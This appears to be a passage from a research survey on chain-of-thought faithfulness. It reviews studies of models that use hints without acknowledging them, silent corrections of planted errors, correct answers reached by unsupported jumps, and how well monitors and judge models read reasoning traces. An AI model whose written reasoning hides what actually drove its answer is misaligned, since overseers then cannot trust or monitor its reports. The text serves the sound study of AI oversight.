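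With metadata hints, the Sonnet judge was sometimes more lenient than the pattern search and accepted vague wording. In one trace, the model wrote that an answer seemed "most consistent with the expected format". The pattern search found no reference to the metadata, but the judge counted the phrase as an indirect reference to the hint. In this case, the judge had a stricter standard for whether the answer depended on the hint, but accepted vaguer evidence of that dependence. The trace alone isn't enough to tell whether the judge was right.

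None of this shows which rate is correct, because Young had no human labels for comparison and all three classifiers read only the visible text. The recommendation is to run at least two classifiers, publish their exact prompts and report the range. A range is more informative than a single figure, but it covers only the definitions the researcher chose to test. The true rate could lie outside it if all the classifiers share a weakness.

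The result also depends on which text the classifier reads. In *Lie to Me* (2026), several reasoning models acknowledged hints in the trace but almost never in the answer shown to the user. *Lie to Me* counted these mentions by keyword, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its measured size.

### Whether silence about a hint proves unfaithfulness

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) argues that failing to mention a hint does not always make a trace unfaithful. Many influences shape a model's computation at once, and a written trace has to leave most of them out. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace can be *incomplete*, because it omits something that mattered, without being unfaithful about what it does include.

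They first reproduced the usual result with three small open models. When a hint changed the answer, the trace failed to acknowledge the hint in roughly 80% of cases or more. They then applied two other tests to the traces that failed.

One test replaced the whole trace with an ellipsis and checked whether the answer changed, which would mean the model had been using the trace. The answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for up to about 60% in one. The other test altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time. It counted a trace as faithful if unlearning any step changed the answer that the model gave without a trace. For one Llama model, at least half of the traces that the researchers could test this way passed in every setting.

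These results show that a trace can affect the answer without mentioning the hint. They are weaker evidence that the trace is faithful, because a model can rely on text that misrepresents its reasons. The second test is also lenient, since a single step is enough for the whole trace to pass.

### Sampling more traces

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. For each question they sampled 128 traces, kept those that ended in the hinted answer, and estimated the probability that at least one of k traces would acknowledge the hint:

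faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of traces that ended in the hinted answer, c is the number of those that acknowledged the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. When the hint came from a professor, faithful@k reached almost 0.9 with 16 traces for one small model but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. Extra traces made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or was a pattern of black squares beside the suggested answer.

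They interpret the rise for the professor's hint as a sign that the model was using the hint every time but only sometimes wrote it down. But the figure could be high even if the model didn't use the hint every time. If each trace independently had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 81%. With a 0.1% chance per trace, it would be under 2%. Different rates of mention could therefore produce both the steep curve and the flat ones, whatever was happening inside the model. A mention in another trace also doesn't help someone who has to rely on only one.

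### How much of a hint's effect passes through the trace

Their strongest evidence comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which separates the effect of a hint into two parts. The *direct* effect is the change in the answer when the researchers add the hint but keep the trace that the model wrote without it. The *indirect* effect is the change when they leave out the hint but insert the trace that the model wrote after seeing it:

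direct effect = p(hint, original trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

Let p be the probability the model assigns to the hinted answer. Suppose p is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the hinted trace. If inserting the hinted trace alone raises p to 0.30, the indirect effect is 0.20. The researchers average each effect over many questions.

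With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not acknowledge the hint. Some of the hint's influence must therefore have passed through the written reasoning. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger, which is consistent with the model taking the answer from the hint and then writing a justification for it.

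This counts against the claim that such traces are purely after-the-fact justifications. Whether the traces are faithful depends on the definition. In one of the examples, the hint led a model to reinterpret an electrical path as a physical path that must stay clear. That step may well have helped produce the hinted answer, but a reader of the trace would not learn that the model adopted this odd interpretation because of the hint. Barez and colleagues, who require an explanation to disclose everything that mattered, would call the trace unfaithful, while Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete.

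They also found that judges can be poor at the apparently simple task of spotting an acknowledgement. They labelled 100 traces by hand and compared their labels with those of their judge, gpt-oss-20b. The judge was right 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. These figures imply that 16 of the traces acknowledged the hint and the judge found 5 of them, while wrongly flagging 9 others. Answering "no" for every trace would have been right 84% of the time. A judge based on GPT-4o wrongly flagged far fewer traces but still missed about three quarters of the acknowledgements.

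Judges that miss acknowledgements make models look less faithful than they are. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the overall pattern stayed the same. Their small models and judge are well behind current ones, so the exact error rates may not carry over. But if a study reports only its judge's accuracy, readers could fail to see that the judge misses acknowledgements, especially if acknowledgements are rare.

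### Faithfulness and monitorability

Many people who run these tests care more about catching bad behaviour than about faithfulness itself. A behaviour is *monitorable* if a monitor can detect it from the trace and the answer more accurately than a simple baseline. Monitorability depends partly on the monitor, whereas faithfulness does not. Researchers often use faithfulness tests as a proxy for monitorability, but in November 2026 Li, Ma and colleagues argued that the two need separate evidence.

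A faithful trace does not help a monitor that cannot understand it. The jury that Li, Ma and colleagues tested on security flaws marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A human expert given the same material agreed moderately well with another person's labels (a kappa of 0.56), while the jury's kappa with either person was only about 0.15. The people evidently understood the material better than the jury did. *C2-Faith* (2026) and other benchmarks use planted mistakes to test a separate question, how well judges find errors in general.

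In their study of expert endorsements, where the monitor made no mistakes, about 73% of the traces mentioned the expert. The researchers then ran seven experiments in which they copied internal activity from a run without the hint into a run with it to find where the hint took effect, but none isolated a specific place. The researchers therefore cannot check whether the mentions matched the hint's actual role, though this does not show that the traces were unfaithful.

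Better monitors could detect more bad behaviour without showing that a trace is faithful, because they might rely on the answer alone or on a trace that does not reflect the computation. Li, Ma and colleagues add that once monitors outperform people, agreement with human labels will no longer be a good test of the monitors. Researchers would need another way to check the monitors' judgments, such as running a reported exploit to see whether it works.

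Under one proposal, anyone who makes a claim about oversight should list the links the claim depends on, from the model to the trace, from the trace to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict. They should also say whether they tested each link and found support, tested it and found none, or assumed it. In these terms, FaithCoT-Bench supports the claim that a judge can partly predict experts' labels, but the link from those labels to the model's computation is an assumption.

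Their example is a university that wants to check whether a tutoring assistant gives in to misleading claims of authority. Based on their study, the university could use the monitor to flag answers swayed by such claims, at least in similar cases, but it would have no basis for presenting the trace to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

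## How often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, and what the flaws are

Flawed positives are evidence about faithfulness only if they are reasonably common and their errors could not have led to the correct answer. Published rates range from well under 1% of correct answers to more than 80%. Differences in the questions and models explain part of this range, and differences in the checkers' standards explain much of the rest.

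### Rates from human checkers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had annotators read open models' solutions to competition problems step by step. The annotators counted a correct answer as a flawed positive if the solution skipped essential steps, contained a logical or calculation error, or misread a concept or the problem. They could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, and they accepted mistakes that the model later corrected.

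One test used 90 problems from the AIME, an American math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For each problem, a reward model picked the best of 256 solutions. Among the correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, 16.0% rested on flawed reasoning. The rate was 25.9% for a model of the same size whose reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the lack of any reward for good steps. But these percentages correspond to 4 of 25 and 7 of 27 correct answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

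Models that get similar numbers of answers right can differ greatly in how often their reasoning is valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to qualifying. On 112 recent competition problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 gave similar numbers of correct answers. Also requiring a valid proof cut Gemini's accuracy by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, so grading errors cannot explain most of this gap.

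However, the judges read only the proof each model presented, not the longer reasoning that o3 does first. A gap in the proof may only mean that o3 left out something it had already worked out. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in a DeepSeek reasoning model. Of its 69 correct solutions, two had errors in the final write-up although the reasoning before it was correct, and many write-ups left out too much to be checked.

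*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a higher rate for Qwen3-4B, a small model, after training that rewarded only final answers. Human annotators judged 152 of its 403 correct answers (38%) to be flawed positives. The researchers then gave leading models of the time 32 questions on which all of Qwen3-4B's correct answers were flawed. GPT-5 produced 4 flawed positives among 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8 among 27, Claude Sonnet 4 11 among 26, and o4-mini 12 among 25. Stronger models also make these errors, but the rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems because the researchers chose questions likely to produce such errors.

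In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions from three more recent models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used both physicists and other models to identify the first false step in any solution that had one. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

### CoT-Pass@K

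Checking many traces by hand takes a lot of work, so some researchers use judge models instead. One such study came from a dispute about *pass@K*, the chance that at least one of K attempts reaches the correct answer. Reinforcement learning makes a model much more likely to succeed on its first attempt. But when K is large, the original model often catches up, which led some researchers to conclude that the training adds no new reasoning ability.

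Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, suspected that the original model was catching up partly by guessing. Someone who picked AIME answers completely at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. They therefore proposed *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is correct and a judge also passes the reasoning:

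CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, K) ÷ C(n, K)

The formula for CoT-Pass@K has the same form as the one for faithful@k, with n as the number of attempts sampled and d as the number with both a correct answer and correct reasoning. Ordinary pass@K replaces d with the number of correct answers. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, four reach the correct answer, and the judge passes the reasoning in only one of those four. Pass@5 is 98%, but CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

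The judge was a small DeepSeek model that assessed each trace three times. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the original model, Qwen2.5-32B, caught up with its trained version on pass@K but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The two models differed much less on easier benchmarks, possibly because the original model could already solve the problems or had seen them before.

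The trained model still produced many flawed positives. Wen and colleagues repeated the training and looked at questions that the model answered correctly almost every time afterward. For the median question, the judge passed the reasoning in only about 70% of correct answers. Further training of this kind could do little to fix the flawed reasoning in the others, because when every attempt at a question is correct, all of them earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from.

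### Why the rates differ

Wen and colleagues analyse training in terms of three probabilities, which also help to explain the range of published rates. Let p be the probability that a trace is sound, α the probability that a sound trace ends in the correct answer, and β the probability that a flawed one does. Then:

share of correct answers that are flawed positives = (1 − p)β ÷ [pα + (1 − p)β]

With α at 0.95, some invented values for p and β give these results:

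| Type of question | p | β | Flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, numerical answer | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Hard, numerical answer | 0.20 | 0.05 | 17% |
| Hard, yes-or-no answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 68% |

Harder questions lower p, and answers that are easy to guess raise β. In human-checked results for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, Wang and colleagues found that the rate of flawed positives rose with the difficulty of the benchmark, which fits the first point. Flawed positives were also longer than other correct solutions, perhaps because longer solutions offer more chances to go wrong. But length is not the whole explanation, because flawed positives were more common on the hardest benchmark than on the AIME, even though they were shorter on average.

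The rate of flawed reasoning may also depend on the language. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) examined 65,000 reasoning traces in six languages. The reasoning failed to support the conclusion at least twice as often in non-Latin scripts as in Latin ones, mostly because of unsupported claims and ambiguous facts.

The measured rate can depend more on how a flaw is defined than on any of this. Li and colleagues checked Llama 3.1 8B's 42 correct answers on GSM8K by hand and found an incorrect trace behind only 1. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports a rate of 59.2% for the closely related Llama 3 8B on the same benchmark, and rates from 44.3% to 83.8% across three small models and three benchmarks.

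Advani had three judges score every step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong, and counted a trace as flawed if its average was below 0.8. This rule flags a four-step trace with two partly flawed steps (an average of 0.75) but not a six-step trace with one wrong step (an average of 0.83). The score measures how much of a trace is flawed, so it can miss a single error that invalidates the argument. The judges agreed with one another only fairly well (a kappa of 0.66).

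Checkers also differ in how they treat omitted steps. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, wrote 200 new Olympiad-level problems that ask for either the best constant in an inequality or the right relation between two expressions, such as ≤ or ≥. Four judges then checked the solutions for logical gaps, unjustified approximations, arithmetic errors and general conclusions drawn from a few test values. When solutions had to pass all four judges, models' accuracy fell by up to 65.5 percentage points, and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%.

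Many of these failures are weak evidence of unfaithfulness. A model can often find the right relation by trying a few numbers, which does not prove the inequality but may be how the model chose its answer. Requiring four passes also creates more chances for false alarms, and the judge for arithmetic errors agreed with human labels only 71% of the time.

Even a good judge model can overestimate how often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps"* compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human annotators on 859 correct answers. Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 solutions the annotators considered flawed, but it also flagged 93 of the 555 they considered sound. It would therefore have put the rate of flawed reasoning at 45%, compared with the annotators' 35%.

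### Six kinds of flaw

To find out what goes wrong in flawed positives, the same researchers sampled 680 solutions by their answer-trained Qwen model to 170 problems from four benchmarks. Gemini drafted a list of flaws, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics revised it and used it to sort the solutions. The last column below, which is not part of their taxonomy, applies the test from the defenders' reply by checking whether the flawed step, carried through the rest of the written argument, leads to the model's answer.

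| Flaw | Example | Count | Does the text lead to the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 | Yes |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 | Yes |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a general rule | 21 | Yes |
| Miracle Step | After some confused working, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 | 21 | No |
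| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case that matters | 18 | Yes |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 | Yes |

By this test, only the Miracle Steps, which are 21 of the 131 flaws, clearly support the conclusion that a trace is unfaithful. Traces with the other flaws could be faithful, although their reasoning is unsound or incomplete. Some of them may still be unfaithful, since a model that already knew an answer could also make an assumption that happened to lead to it.

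One solution that Wen and colleagues examined shows how hard such cases are to classify. The problem concerned a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B treated the rhombus as a square and placed the intersection of its diagonals on the curve, although the problem puts it at the origin. Its algebra then gave 480, the correct answer. The text of the solution doesn't show whether two bad mistakes happened to produce the right number out of a thousand possibilities or the model was working towards a number it had seen before.

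Unexplained jumps are easier to interpret. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a Llama model was given a difficult problem about pairs of subsets. It wrote seven steps with headings, each describing what to calculate, but did none of the calculations. It then gave the correct answer, 245. The written steps could not have produced that number, and a blind guess would be right about once in a thousand attempts.

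A contradiction in the written reasoning can also show that the answer was not produced by the steps given. Advani gives the example of a model that is asked for 15% of 80 and writes 80 × 0.2 = 12. The answer is right, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the model must have reached 12 some other way. It may simply have used 0.15 and written 0.2 by mistake.

### Are Miracle Steps recalled answers?

The researchers who named Miracle Steps suspected that the model had memorised the answers and could not reconstruct a derivation. To test this, they made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had contained Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems whose solutions had other flaws.

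This fits their explanation but is fairly weak support for it, and they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. The taxonomy contains just 21 Miracle Steps, so the gap may be due to a few problems. Many of the answers are also small whole numbers, which a model could guess by chance within 64 candidates. A model that produces the right answer without showing any working may have computed it internally instead of recalling it. This last doubt matters less for faithfulness, because in either case the answer did not come from the written steps.

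### Training against flawed positives

The researchers also tried to remove these flaws through training. For each training problem, Gemini wrote a rubric listing what a sound solution must establish, with particular attention to unsupported jumps and unchecked assumptions. They then trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric, and used that score as the reward instead of whether the final answer was correct.

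The effect was large on the 2024 AIME problems. The chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Across the benchmarks, Gemini's counts of individual flaws changed as follows:

| Flaw | Reward for the answer | Reward from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle Step | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected precondition | 232 | 113 |
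| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Errors that did not affect the answer became more common after retraining. The researchers attribute this to longer solutions, which include more checks and side calculations where a slip can occur. A flawed positive from the retrained model is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than one from the original, because its flaw is more likely to be a harmless slip and less likely to be a jump.

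Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the reward model and judged the results, so the retrained model may partly have learned to write reasoning that Gemini rates highly. The human labels show no sign that Gemini's judgments were biased towards the retrained model, but they suggest a smaller overall improvement than Gemini's judgments do. Annotators found flaws in 38% of the original model's correct answers and in about 33% of the retrained model's, although they were checking Gemini's accuracy, not comparing the two models. The reward also depends only on the text, so a model that still recalls its answers could earn it by writing a proper derivation for them.

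### The errors in the physics solutions

Yeadon and colleagues went further than counting flawed positives and recorded what part each error played in the solution. Their definition of an error was strict in one respect and lenient in another. Any false statement counted, even if the model later repaired it or never used it, but a missing derivation did not. They also excluded multiple-choice questions, which made lucky guesses less likely. The 24 errors fell into four groups:

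- Eight were in exploratory working, or the model openly repaired them. In a problem about a quantum channel, one model claimed that a certain matrix had rank one. Several steps later it calculated the correct rank, and the false claim played no part in the final derivation.
- Seven were in supplementary claims that the answer did not need. One model misdescribed the phase of a wave passing through a slab of material, when the question asked only for the amplitude.
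- Seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not change the answer. In one case, the same mistaken factor appeared in two sums and cancelled when the model combined them.
- Two were in the argument for the answer itself.

One of these last two solutions concerned a violin with a mute on its bridge. The question asked which group of parameters in a model of the violin would change, and whether the last parameter in the group would go up or down. That parameter was a resonance frequency, but the AI model argued that an amplitude would fall and answered "down". The answer was correct because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency too.

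The other concerned Kaluza–Klein theory, in which extra dimensions of space give rise to a series of heavier versions of each particle. The task was to count the values in one such series that lie below 14. The model's reasoning relied on the false claim that every nonzero value occurs exactly twice, and it also used a wrong frequency in its estimate. The two values it treated as identical are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the model's count of three, including the zero, was correct.

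Yeadon and colleagues say both models got lucky, and the traces support this. "Down" is one of only two possible directions, and a small count is not hard to get right by chance. In both cases the written argument, mistakes included, leads to the model's answer, so the errors, though serious, give little reason to think the answer came from anywhere else.

The other 22 errors are no better as evidence, because the model openly corrected them or they didn't affect the answer. Annotators following Wang and colleagues' rules would have excused most of them. Counting only the two failures in the main argument would lower the rate of flawed positives from 16% to 1.3% of correct answers.

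None of the 24 is clearly a case of the most telling kind, in which a model jumps to a correct answer that its text does not lead to. The physics solutions may still include such jumps. The study did not count a missing derivation as an error, so a solution that jumped to the right result without saying anything false would be among the 130 it classed as error-free.

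## Whether a flawed step means the text did not produce the answer

When a trace contains a wrong step and still ends in the right answer, the model may have ignored the step, corrected it or reached the answer by chance. To find out which, researchers change the trace and check whether the answer changes too.

Several of the tests described earlier, such as adding mistakes to a trace or replacing it with dots, come from a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, according to *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025). *CASE* (2026) still scores faithfulness partly by the share of answers that change when dots replace the trace and by how much the answer responds to altered reasoning. Under such a rule, a model that corrects an added mistake gets a worse score for keeping its original answer.

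### Two kinds of recovery

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, examined what models do when a mistake is added to their reasoning. They collected reasoning traces with sound steps and correct answers from three leading models of the time, on four sets of mathematical word problems. In each trace they changed one number in a critical calculation, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They checked by hand that carrying the wrong number through would give a wrong answer, so they counted a correct answer as *error recovery*.

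One problem asked how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if Terry eats two a day and four cost $5. Terry needs 60 ÷ 4 = 15 sets of four, but the researchers changed the 15 in the trace to 16. The model extended the number to 16.5 and answered $82.50 instead of the correct $75.

Three annotators sorted the recoveries by what the model wrote next. They labelled a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or stated the right value directly after the wrong one. They labelled it unfaithful if the right value returned with no visible source, or after text that made no sense. These are the results on GSM8K for small errors, which added 1 to the number, and large ones, which added 101:

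| Model | Error | Recovered | Faithfully | Unfaithfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79.0% | 50.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 97.8% | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 67.7% | 2.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 89.7% | 1.8% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 31.7% | 2.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 79.3% | 7.0% | 72.3% |

In GPT-4, 83% of recoveries from large errors were faithful, compared with only 2% in Claude. A correct answer after a critical error is therefore not evidence of unfaithfulness until someone has checked whether the text corrects the error, and this check matters more for some models than for others.

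All three models recovered more often from large errors, which are easier to notice. GPT-4's increase came entirely from faithful recoveries, and Claude's entirely from unfaithful ones. Scattering ten wrong characters through the earlier text, to suggest that the trace might contain mistakes, had a similar effect. On GSM8K, GPT-4's faithful recoveries rose from 52% to 69% and its unfaithful ones fell from 27% to 14%, while Claude's unfaithful recoveries rose from 66% to 97%. An instruction to notice and fix mistakes did more to make Claude state its corrections, raising its faithful recoveries from 3% to 16%.

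Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery, because the same change affects them differently. They say that whatever increases one kind reduces the other, but for Llama both kinds increased with the size of the error. The results also fit a single mechanism, in which a model detects the error and works out the right value in the same way each time but only sometimes writes down the correction.

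Another experiment suggests that GPT-4 was using the text even when it recovered from an error. On GSM8K it recovered from 95% of errors in a number that it could copy from earlier in the problem or trace, and from 79% of errors in a newly calculated number. When the wrong number appeared twice, it recovered only 26% of the time. Repeating the error would make no difference if the model ignored its trace. On two easier datasets, though, repetition raised the rate of unfaithful recoveries, from 23% to 36% on one and from 21% to 41% on the other.

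A model can also use one part of a trace and override another. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in two places. GPT-4 used the wrong figure to calculate that Daisy has $173, then added up $100, $125 and $173. It had restored Samantha's amount without saying so but kept the error in Daisy's, so its total of $398 was wrong.

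### Reasoning models often correct themselves openly

None of those three models was a reasoning model. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the traces of nine open reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine models could solve. They made each edit at five points in the trace and sampled eight continuations each time. The edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a passage from Wikipedia.

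The models nearly always recovered, although the smallest did so less reliably. Expressions of doubt became much more frequent right after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. In one trace, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model wrote that this was not quite right and went back to the problem's stated condition. The answer stayed the same because the model had read the false rule and rejected it.

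Doubt is only a rough sign that a model has found an error. When the researchers inserted a correct step written by another model, one model began its reply with "Wait" and then agreed with the step. Doubt was only slightly more common in traces that reached the right answer than in those that did not. The researchers did not sort individual recoveries into open and silent ones, so the study does not provide a modern equivalent of the table above.

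### RFEval

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested twelve open reasoning models on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The researchers placed this reasoning at the start of the tested model's trace, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They then compared the result with the model's ordinary output for the same problem.

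Their definition of faithfulness depends on the *stance* of each part of the output, meaning the answer that the part supports. They divided outputs into the reasoning, an optional explanation and the final answer. A model is faithful on a problem if it meets two conditions:

- *Stance consistency*: each part supports the same answer as the part before it, or explicitly identifies a flaw that justifies the change. This must hold both with and without the planted reasoning.
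- *Causal influence*: the planted reasoning changes the stance of the model's own reasoning, its final answer or both.

The researchers counted only cases in which the planted reasoning supported a different answer than the model's original reasoning did. The judge, again o3, identified which answer each piece of reasoning supported and agreed closely with human annotators.

By this definition, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 26% for Magistral Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Across subjects, it ranged from 24% in code generation to 70% in law, with mathematics at 28%. Few of these failures would have been visible without the intervention. Qwen3-32B's ordinary outputs, for example, were consistent 99% of the time.

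The second condition creates a problem when a model corrects the planted error. In one example, a model originally answered 4 to a geometry problem about a minimum distance, and the planted reasoning gave 16. The model identified 16 as the square of the distance and answered 4 again. This correction makes its output consistent, but its reasoning and answer are the same as before. Under the published formulas, the planted text therefore had no causal influence and the model was unfaithful. The same formulas would have rated the model faithful if it had accepted 16 and used it through to its final answer.

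Any output that fails only the second condition must be an open correction of this kind, because the model has returned to its original stance, which differs from that of the planted reasoning, and it can do so consistently only by identifying the flaw. Han and colleagues attribute 54% of the failures in mathematics and 51% of those in code to a lack of causal influence. Some of these failures may be silent corrections, which fail both conditions, but the rest are open corrections. The paper presents one self-correction as faithful, but its formulas allow this only if the model's final stance differed from its original one.

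The 49.7% includes both silent and open corrections, but only silent ones count against a trace, so it does not estimate how often traces misrepresent how models reach their answers. A model that accepts everything in its trace can also score well.

This also complicates one of the paper's conclusions about training. In two families of small models, adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the faithfulness score, from 60% to 46% and from 61% to 51%. Han and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers do not encourage coherent reasoning. But the added training could also lower the score by making a model better at rejecting bad reasoning. In the first family, a lack of causal influence accounted for 69% of failures in the model trained both ways, compared with 38% in a version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

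### Accuracy and faithfulness

Han and colleagues also examined whether more accurate models are more faithful. Across combinations of model and task, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31) after they controlled for differences between models and between tasks. They conclude that accuracy is not a reliable proxy for faithfulness.

The interval is consistent with either a modest link or none. RFEval's setup also makes a positive link harder to find, because the planted reasoning leads to a wrong answer, and a model that follows it coherently is both faithful and wrong. FaithCoT-Bench, whose annotators read unedited traces, found a correlation of 0.29 between correct answers and faithful traces. That figure compares individual answers, whereas RFEval's compares average rates. Both correlations are too low for a correct answer to be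 strong evidence that its trace is faithful.

### Training that rewards only the answer

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (ICML), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answer depends on its trace, and how this changes when training rewards only correct answers. They did this without planting errors in the trace.

Their first measure, the *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR), comes from cutting the trace short. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, they made the model answer immediately and recorded the probability of the answer that it gave after the full trace. They then calculated:

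CIR = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability of that answer after the first k tokens, p_T is its probability after all T tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. CIR is close to zero if the model gives its final answer a probability of 0.95 before it writes anything and the probability stays there. CIR is high if the probability stays at 0.10 until the last few steps and then jumps to 0.95.

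The second measure, *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers deleted the answer from the trace and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two replies match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with several steps missing.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR fell on 17. The final CIR was below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Across all the puzzles, gains in accuracy did not correlate significantly with gains in CIR.

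The researchers tested whether the model needed its traces by repeating the training with a model that answered without reasoning. On the puzzles where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that answered directly did about as well as the one that reasoned, averaging 5 points better. On the other puzzles, the model that reasoned did 18 points better. The traces in the first group were therefore mostly unnecessary. On one of those puzzles, which involved transforming a matrix, the traces had shrunk to general plans that left out the intermediate matrices.

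Two changes to the training restored the trace's role in producing the answer. One was to train the model first on a few worked examples from a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers left out. On eight puzzles where both measures had been close to zero, 64 examples raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65, and accuracy also rose. The other was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding either one generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same.

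On a puzzle where CIR is close to zero, a flawed positive adds little to what the low CIR already shows. An error in the trace could hardly have spoiled the answer, so a correct answer after an error is expected. The traces without errors did not produce their answers either. Flawed positives are more informative on tasks where the model uses its trace only some of the time.

CIR can also be low for a model that does use its trace. If the model works out the answer in the first third of the text and spends the rest checking it, cutting the later part has no effect. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Ye, Loffgren and colleagues corrupted single steps, removed everything after them and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. Steps after the first 70% to 85% of the trace had little effect, or even a negative one. So if an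 error near the end leaves the answer unchanged, earlier steps may still have produced it.

### Why an edited trace can mislead

An edited trace contains text that the model might never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared such edits with sentences that the model produced when it was repeatedly resampled from the same point. In scenarios where models had to decide how to act, handwritten sentences barely changed the decisions, whereas the model's own alternatives with a similar meaning sometimes changed them completely. The models often ignored the handwritten sentences or quickly overrode them. A researcher who tested only the handwritten sentences would have wrongly concluded that this part of the trace had little influence.

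The problem seems to be smaller in mathematics, where handwritten sentences had no immediate effect on the reasoning in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for the model's own alternatives. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

They also found that a model often restates an idea that has been removed. If a researcher deletes a step and the answer stays the same, the step may have been unimportant, or the model may have written it again a few lines later. To separate the two, they resampled until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the trace, and only then measured the effect on the outcome.

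A changed answer can also be misleading. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, the edit that most consistently reduced accuracy was a paraphrase that kept the meaning of every step. The paraphrased traces contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, often more briefly. The models' answers depended on the text's style as well as its content. A test that changes a number should therefore include a comparison edit that changes only the wording.

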